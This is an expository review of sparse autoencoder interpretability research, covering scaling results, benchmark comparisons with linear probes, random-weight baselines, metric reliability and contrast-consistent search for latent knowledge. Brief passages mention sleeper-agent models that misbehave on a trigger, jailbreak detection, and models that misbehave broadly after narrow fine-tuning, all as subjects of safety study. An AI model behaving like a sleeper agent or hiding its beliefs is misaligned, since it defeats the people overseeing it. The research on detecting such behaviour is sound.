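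To see what was typical, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at the whole range of each one's activity, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their strongest examples. He scored 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons, and the researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't even guess what the typical neuron meant. In another test, the language model Claude used a description of a latent or neuron to judge which next words it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

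As a null baseline, they also trained an SAE on the model with its weights shuffled. Many of its latents were for single words, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

This work was careful by the standards of earlier cases. It included a blind rating, a null baseline and tests of how the latents affected the model's output, although the only human rater belonged to the team and the model was tiny. It supported the claim that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons. But comparing them with neurons couldn't show whether SAEs were worth using for a particular job, because people who wanted to detect or change something in a model already had linear probes and steering vectors.

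The main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and a version with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised readers not to rely on these figures, because they expected each further improvement to need more latents than the last.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2

The obvious doubt was whether the method would work on a model that people used. Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that in mid-2023 he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2024 that scaling SAEs to larger models was one of its two main goals.

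In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they weren't active on any of 10 million tokens.

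One latent was active on mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers held it at a high value, Claude invented an error message for code that had no error. When they held it at a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Some latents also responded to images, although the SAEs had seen only text. On automated measures, 100 randomly chosen latents were much more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

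The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. A concept usually got a latent only if it was common enough in the training text, so a dictionary would need roughly a billion working latents to include a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude took, unless someone found a more efficient method.

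Templeton and colleagues had no agreed way to judge a dictionary, so they used the training loss to decide how to split their computing budget between more latents and more data. They said that the loss was only a proxy for interpretability. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, it improved the proxy metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They had mostly solved the problem of dead latents, which made up only 7% of the total, and they found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries and computing budgets grew. This predictability makes a project easy to plan and fund, since each increase in spending brings a measurable gain. But Gao and colleagues wrote that better reconstruction wasn't the goal, and that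 many of the activations they sampled from GPT-4's latents still had no single clear meaning.

Two months later, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models. The SAEs had over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlapped. Training them took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes). Lieberum and colleagues noted that there was still no consensus on how to reliably measure an SAE's quality.

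Google DeepMind gave these SAEs away because most academic groups couldn't afford to train their own. The release was useful to the field and made SAE projects much cheaper to start. Each new project added tools and experience that helped the next, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

### A 98% score and a tenth of the compute

The GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues put this figure in a footnote because they considered the measure misleading. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE in place, which was about 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

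Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that few people outside the field realised how badly SAEs degraded a model's performance. He estimated that inserting a typical SAE reduced a model to the level of one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. That estimate was for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model would require several. He explained that the usual scores hid the problem because, once a model is good, even small improvements in loss take a lot of computation, so a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from a great deal of training.

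Leo Gao mostly agreed, and said that scores based on replacing activations with zeros were misleadingly high. He wanted to measure both reconstruction and whether people could write explanations that captured exactly when each latent was active. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team, also accepted the point, but noted that converting loss into computation is hard for most models. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway, and thought researchers should judge them by their performance on practical tasks.

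Nanda's reply seems right, though it makes a weaker case for SAEs than the headline scores had suggested. A reconstructed activation that loses most of the benefit of GPT-4's training can't fully capture what GPT-4 computes. It may still contain the particular concept a safety researcher is looking for, but only a test on that concept would show whether it does.

### Doubts about features and labels

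In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a member of the same team, questioned the theory that features are directions. He pointed out that researchers often stated it vaguely and that some versions were more plausible than others. They ranged from the fairly modest claim that networks represent some concepts as directions to the much stronger claim that a network's whole computation consists of such features, so that a complete dictionary would explain the model. SAEs could find many interpretable directions even if only the modest version were true, so their successes in 2023 and 2024 didn't support the strong one. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong.

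*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praised the work but criticised its labels. It warned that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates that latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had seen that weak activations were less specific, and argued that strong ones matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but if the latent were used for monitoring, an alarm triggered whenever it was active would usually be false.

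### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Claude results, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. He expected it to show that latents look coherent to people (99%), change the model's behaviour through hand-picked latents (95%) and present a hand-picked example of a useful type of task (80%). Most of the other seven predictions would have required SAEs to compete with other techniques, and he gave each of the seven a probability between 5% and 25%. They included finding and removing a harmful behaviour (25%), detecting unusual inputs (15%) and making arbitrary edits to the model (5%).

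Casper (2024) reported in *EIS XIII*, on the day the paper appeared, that his three likely predictions had come true and the other seven hadn't. He scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that didn't, where p was the probability he had given it. The expected score under his probabilities was zero, and the paper got −0.74. This shortfall is not very surprising, because if the seven outcomes were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none would happen.

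Casper's main complaint doesn't depend on the score. He wrote that Anthropic kept presenting attractive, selected examples and had not shown that its methods beat the alternatives on a practical task. He wondered whether the work did more for the company's image than for safety. Some readers thought this too harsh and replied that only a company like Anthropic could test whether SAEs worked on a large commercial model, and that finding out was valuable. One asked whether steering Claude wasn't already a practical task. Casper answered that a proper test would start from a fixed list of changes, such as the fact edits Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computation at the start and little afterwards.

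Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025.

### Tests that researchers could have run in 2024

Researchers could not directly test some of the properties they hoped SAEs had. They had no list of a model's true concepts, so they could not say what share of them a dictionary had found. It was also hard to measure how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present, because this requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and researchers had no good way to produce one for abstract ideas.

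Templeton and colleagues compared SAE latents with probe directions. They built the directions by subtracting the model's activations on one or a few negative examples from those on positive examples, using the same examples that had helped them find the latents. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model even where the latents succeeded. Probes built from so little data are a weak baseline, so the comparison favoured SAEs. Templeton and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage mattered in practice. That year, Google DeepMind built steering vectors from latents and found that they beat ordinary steering vectors in some cases but not in others.

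Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text, and measured how well the best single latent could do each task. Latents easily outperformed the best single entry of the activation vector. The most informative test would have compared them with a linear probe, which uses all the entries at once. Gao and colleagues did not make this comparison, although training a probe on each dataset would have taken little compute.

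Samuel Marks and colleagues had already tried SAEs on a practical problem in early 2024. They used them to remove an unintended signal from a classifier without labelled data that distinguished that signal from the intended one. Casper praised this as the kind of work he wanted to see.

Researchers could already have tested SAEs on hidden behaviour. They had trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until a trigger appears, and had found that linear probes could predict when such a model was about to misbehave. Templeton and colleagues said they hoped to study which latents are active in a sleeper agent and how those latents relate to the probes. When Lieberum and colleagues released the 400 SAEs, they included detecting jailbreaks, "compared to fair baselines", in a list of open problems.

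## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested, 2024–2026

From late 2024, researchers began comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with methods that needed less compute, on tasks with known answers, and the SAEs usually lost. Other researchers replaced parts of an SAE, or all the weights of the language model it was trained on, with random numbers, and found that some of the standard scores barely fell. SAEs did help researchers notice things in their data that they hadn't thought to look for, though simpler methods could often find the same things.

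### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible today. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts sent to Google's Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

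The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench dataset, some with jailbreaks added, and the ordinary ones came from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

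They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. This measure is called AUC. The results were:

- A linear probe on the full activations scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts.
- A probe that used only the best single latent couldn't even fit the training data.
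- A probe that used about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on familiar prompts, but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution ones.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They checked whether the SAEs did worse than the linear probe because they had been trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap, and training new ones from scratch on conversations did no better. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on out-of-distribution prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the SAE was fine-tuned.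 The SAEs were therefore losing information about harmful intent, which a test on familiar prompts would hardly have shown.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes generalised badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed some of those concepts or learned blurred versions of them. A good SAE would also contain clean latents for misleading patterns, and a probe could pick those as easily as the right ones. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should perform best on this test.

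Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, the SAEs could at best have matched it, so the experiment can't show how the two compare on harder tasks. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, which helped the linear probe as well. They found the result disheartening but not reason enough on its own to change direction. They did so because other groups had got similar results as well.

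### Probing on 113 datasets

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had looked for conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. They trained detectors on as few as two examples, on very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels flipped, or tested them on a different kind of data from the training data.

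The researchers simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test results. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs were useful, the method chosen the second time should do better on average.

With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe won the contest on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, SAE probes won on up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so in those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. The SAE probe had no advantage when labels were wrong and often did worse when the test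 data differed. The main results held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they compared each method's best result on the test data. When they had to choose a method using validation data instead, they could not tell in advance which would win, and the advantage disappeared.

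One latent had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

These results seemed to contradict Anthropic's October 2024 report that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Anthropic's SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use the whole prompt too and learn how much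 weight to give each token. Anthropic had also given its ordinary probes the whole prompt, but by taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector, which works badly because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own.

Newer SAEs weren't clearly better either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, while reconstruction was steadily improving. Probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but not by a statistically significant amount. The last of the eight was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the small ones have to capture general concepts by themselves. This is meant to prevent *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept, such as words that start with S, fails to activate on a word that has its own latent. Smith and colleagues thought the design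 had made real progress on that problem. If they were right, reducing absorption did not by itself make SAEs much better at probing.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing, like reconstruction error, as a proxy, but a better one. Even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Steering, and a comparison with neurons

Before these experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers, both from late 2024, reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. In one, SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic facts in GPT-2 small. In the other, suppressing latents was less effective than existing unlearning methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

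AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering, the use for which SAEs were best known after Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. SAEs lost to simple baselines both at steering Gemma 2 models towards a concept and at detecting one. Putting the request in the prompt steered the models best. Prompting isn't always a substitute, since a researcher can't suppress a model's awareness of being tested just by telling it not to notice. But it is the obvious way to make a model write about a chosen subject, and the early demonstrations had not compared SAEs with it.

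Part of the problem was how people chose latents. A label describes the text on which a latent is active, but a latent that is active on text about a concept won't necessarily make the model write about that concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead chose latents by their effect on the model's output, and found that this made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. AxBench's result therefore applies to SAEs as people commonly used them and isn't a limit on what they can do.

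A second benchmark, MIB (2025), tested how well methods locate a particular variable in a model's computation. SAE latents did no better than individual entries of the activation vector, and a method trained with labels did best. Bricken and colleagues found that latents are easier than neurons for a person to describe, but they may not be better units for finding or changing what the model computes.

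### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random language models using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and trained SAEs on the result. They also tested Pythia with its initial, untrained weights, and a version that kept the trained word embeddings but randomised everything else. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a repeated word gave a different input each time.

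The comparison of trained and random models mainly used *fuzzing*, a version of the automated interpretability score in which a language model sees passages with certain words marked and judges from a latent's description whether the latent is active on those words. For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. Explained variance and other reconstruction scores were often similar too.

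There is a simple reason why a random network can produce tidy latents. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, a = c₁d₁ + … + cₘdₘ, because any one passage involves only a few of the many things that language can be about. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wa = c₁(Wd₁) + … + cₘ(Wdₘ)

which is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. An SAE trained on Wa can in principle recover the same concepts as one trained on a. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments random networks kept this structure and sometimes sharpened it. They did not establish how much of the effect in full-sized models comes from this.

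Heap and colleagues did find one measurement that separated trained models from random ones, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things. SAEs trained on real models therefore do seem to capture something the models learned in training. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this because a latent for a single word is very easy to describe.

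Earlier work on chess had suggested the same. SAEs trained on a chess-playing model recovered much more meaningful structure than SAEs trained on one with random weights. The researchers knew the state of the board, so they could check the latents against it instead of against descriptions.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them in a space of only 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the data from the start, which nobody can arrange with a real model.

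TopK, the design that OpenAI had used on GPT-4, found 43% of the features in the setting where the other three designs found only 7–9%, although it explained about as much of the variance as they did. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the features, while the other three explained about 67% of the variance and found almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

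TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task was possible, so the data alone don't explain why the other designs did worse. Korznikov and colleagues think the difference comes from how strictly each design limits the number of active latents. TopK allows exactly 20 for every input, while BatchTopK only requires an average of 20 over a batch, which leaves more room for solutions that reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. TopK also did best on a separate set of artificial data in which features are correlated, as they presumably are in real models.

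They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. That argument is weak, because if the scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones, similar scores don't show that TopK had learned nothing.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues built three null baselines for real activations. The first fixes the dictionary's directions at random values and trains the rest. The second fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so that chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The third lets the directions move during training but keeps them close to their random starting points, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

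They had noticed that ordinary SAEs do much of their learning while their directions change little. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions were still close to their initial values.

Besides the near-tie on interpretability, the headline comparisons were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, with the partly random SAEs first. The two comparisons use different baselines, however. These are the results for BatchTopK at the main layer they tested, in Gemma 2 2B:

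| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the normal SAE on everything. Across all models, layers and designs, normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

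The probing scores are still a warning, because an SAE with random directions closed most of the gap between guessing, which would score 0.5, and a normal SAE. A dictionary of more than 70,000 latents will contain some that match a given concept by luck, and the test picks the best of them.

The editing result is less convincing. In this test, researchers swap a word's latent values for those of another word, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still knowing that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At the other layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that matched them would show little. At the layer where normal SAEs clearly worked, only the SAEs whose directions could move did about as well.

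Those SAEs aren't very random, because their directions can move far enough from their starting points to learn a good deal about a feature. This may be why the baseline did so well. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so these SAEs almost certainly couldn't represent a feature exactly. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

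The comparison establishes that a good score on these benchmarks is not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues claim only this, and they call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They also propose that anyone presenting a new SAE design report the three baselines with it.

### What the scores measure

If partly random SAEs can score well, it matters which scores track the property people want. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, approached this through theory. They showed that training can reward an SAE for mixing concepts. Suppose that two concepts, A and B, appear together in 20% of inputs and each appears alone in 5%. The SAE has two latents, only one can be active at a time, and a latent is either fully on or off. The error is the number of concepts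 that are missing or wrongly added:

- With one latent for A and one for B, the SAE misses a concept whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.20.
- With one latent for A and B together and one for A alone, it goes wrong only when B appears alone, for an average error of 0.05.

The SAE with a mixed latent reconstructs the data better, so training pushes the SAE toward mixing. Mixing helps when concepts often appear together and the SAE can use only a few latents at once.

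From this they derived a test for scores. If an SAE uses fewer active latents than another and has a lower error, it is under more pressure to mix concepts, so a good measure should rate it at least as polysemantic. They applied the test to existing SAEs' results on SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE metrics. A perfect measure would misorder no pairs of SAEs, and a random one would misorder half. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the automated interpretability score misordered 89% of pairs. Sparse probing did best, with 35%, and several other metrics were close to 50%. For an older SAE design, nearly every metric tended to order pairs wrongly.

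The 89% error rate may reflect a fault in the test. The theory concerns the best possible SAE of a given kind under each limit, while the test compares particular trained ones. Among similar SAEs, using fewer latents normally raises the error. When one SAE in a pair uses fewer latents and also has a lower error, the two may therefore differ in some other way, such as dictionary size, and a larger dictionary could have purer latents as well as a lower error. Mencattini and colleagues present the test as a condition that a good measure must meet, not as a direct measurement of polysemanticity, and their strongest results assume an idealised model. Their finding adds to the doubts about the automated score but doesn't establish what the score measures.

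A more basic requirement is that a score should come out about the same when someone measures it twice. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for four versions of the automated score. *Simulation* is OpenAI's original version. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to pick out the passages on which the latent is active, and fuzzing does the same for marked words. *Purity* measures whether strong activity is limited to the concept described. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. By the usual standard, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. These are the results for the larger of their two models, Apertus 8B:

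| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

For three of the four versions, the ten best latents in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another sample of the same text about as much as chance would predict. The scoring choices also affected scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation on the smaller model, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Small differences between designs in separate papers may therefore come from the scoring.

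Averages over many latents were much steadier than the scores of individual latents. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable in every condition. The main result from Heap and colleagues probably still holds, because they compared averages over 100 latents, their control still scored near chance, and detection gave similar results. But the instability is a reason not to read much into small gaps between models. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they are right.

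An average interpretability score can be misleading even when it is repeatable. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which a small set of uninterpretable latents does nearly all the reconstruction, while a huge number of others each respond to one particular pair of words. Its average interpretability would be excellent because the interpretable latents far outnumber the rest. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, still lists the reliability of proxies among its open problems.

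### SAEs as tools of discovery

In all the tests of probing and steering, the researchers chose the concept in advance. An SAE can be trained without choosing one, so its supporters argue that it should be judged on how well it finds things nobody had specified.

When Smith and colleagues checked which sparse autoencoder latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have done well by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed the data, and they weren't sure they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

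Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, then tried to reproduce them without SAEs. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

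Their other example was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe's disagreements with the labels also revealed the labelling errors. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right much more often than the probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. Over all the sentences, the two matched the corrected labels about equally well.

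The remaining advantage of SAEs is mostly convenience, though it may be a large one. Libraries of labelled latents already exist, and Kantamneni and Engels found them considerably easier to use than their own workaround. They also suspected that the workaround would miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third strongest, because a single probe mixes everything it uses into one direction. An SAE lists the patterns separately. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE can come from a different model than the one under study, since a fault in the data will show up in that model's latents too. Nobody has yet timed people searching for unknown faults with and without an SAE, which would be the fairest test of this advantage.

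A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised a more fundamental objection to the probing results, which was that even perfect SAEs might do worse than ordinary probes. Having an SAE for every layer of a model, with one latent for each of its concepts and no reconstruction error, would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers. But some probing tasks may depend on many concepts at once, and others on concepts that the model doesn't represent at the one layer tested. In both cases an ordinary probe could do reasonably well by combining many weak clues, while a probe limited to a few latents could not.

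The reply granted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, and that testing a single layer favoured ordinary probes, though probably not by much. It also pointed out that if SAEs capture the model's own concepts, as this defence implies, and those aren't the ones people care about, SAEs are much less useful in practice. The objection also applies to an ideal SAE, whereas most real ones tested on artificial data were far from ideal.

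SAEs have had some successes on practical problems. In 2024, one project used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and did better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues regarded this and most other wins over proper baselines as somewhat niche or contrived, because the concepts were simple ones that an SAE easily captures. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs on a harder problem, explaining why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely. They compared SAE latents before and after the training and found one, associated with toxic characters, that strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour. Nobody could have trained a probe for that concept in advance, because there were no labelled examples of it.

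Discoveries like this show that an SAE can lead researchers to something important, but not that the researchers needed one. Testing that requires giving the same model to teams with and without SAEs and seeing which teams find the hidden cause, as later blind audits did.

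## Tests of what a model believes and intends, 2022–2026

Safety researchers want to know what a language model believes, even when it writes something else, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise a test. They have looked for answers in its activations, its written reasoning and its behaviour in staged dilemmas. Several of these methods did well on the cases their designers had built but worse on others. Researchers checked early whether written reasoning could be trusted, and the results were discouraging from the start.

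### Contrast-consistent search

A linear probe for truth normally needs statements that people have labelled as true or false. This is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method works as follows:

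1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations on both. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations into a probability p that the text is true, by making the following loss as small as possible on average.

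[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 0.5 to both answers, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 1 and 0, the loss is zero.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten collections of questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative. These percentages are averages over five models. The team left out a sixth because it had trained on most of the test collections.

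| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| The model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS was attractive because it was trained without labels and was still more accurate than the model's own answers. Its accuracy also depended less on the wording of the question. The training loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

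But these questions had known answers, and accuracy on them is only a proxy for finding what a model knows. In a more direct test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, hoping the model would imitate the mistakes while still representing the correct answers internally. Most of the models weren't misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence that a probe can find information that a model's answers don't reflect, but it comes from one model and one kind of prompt.

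### Other features that satisfy the same loss

The argument for CCS was that few features of a model's activations other than truth would behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-no property of a question can do so.

A probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 if a question has an even number of words, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the best possible score. Yet the probe answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of words, whether or not that is correct. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe, even one that isn't perfectly confident, can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers and has the same loss.

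The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, added a random word to the end of each prompt about a film review, "Banana" for half of them and "Shed" for the rest. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different starting points. On the original prompts, CCS and two other methods that don't use labels classified the reviews well. With the added words, the accuracy of all three fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

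Real data is unlikely to contain anything so crude, so the next experiment inserted an opinion. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude and left the model to infer how she would classify texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her view on those texts, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

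These prompts made failure more likely, and with a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to state her opinion more emphatically before the effect was equally clear. The results still undermine the reason for trusting CCS. If CCS finds whatever stands out most in the activations, a high score on film reviews shows that the reviewer's opinion stands out there, not that truth will stand out when a model is deceiving someone. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods, because a model has to represent the beliefs of other people and characters as well as its own knowledge, and those beliefs are just as consistent.

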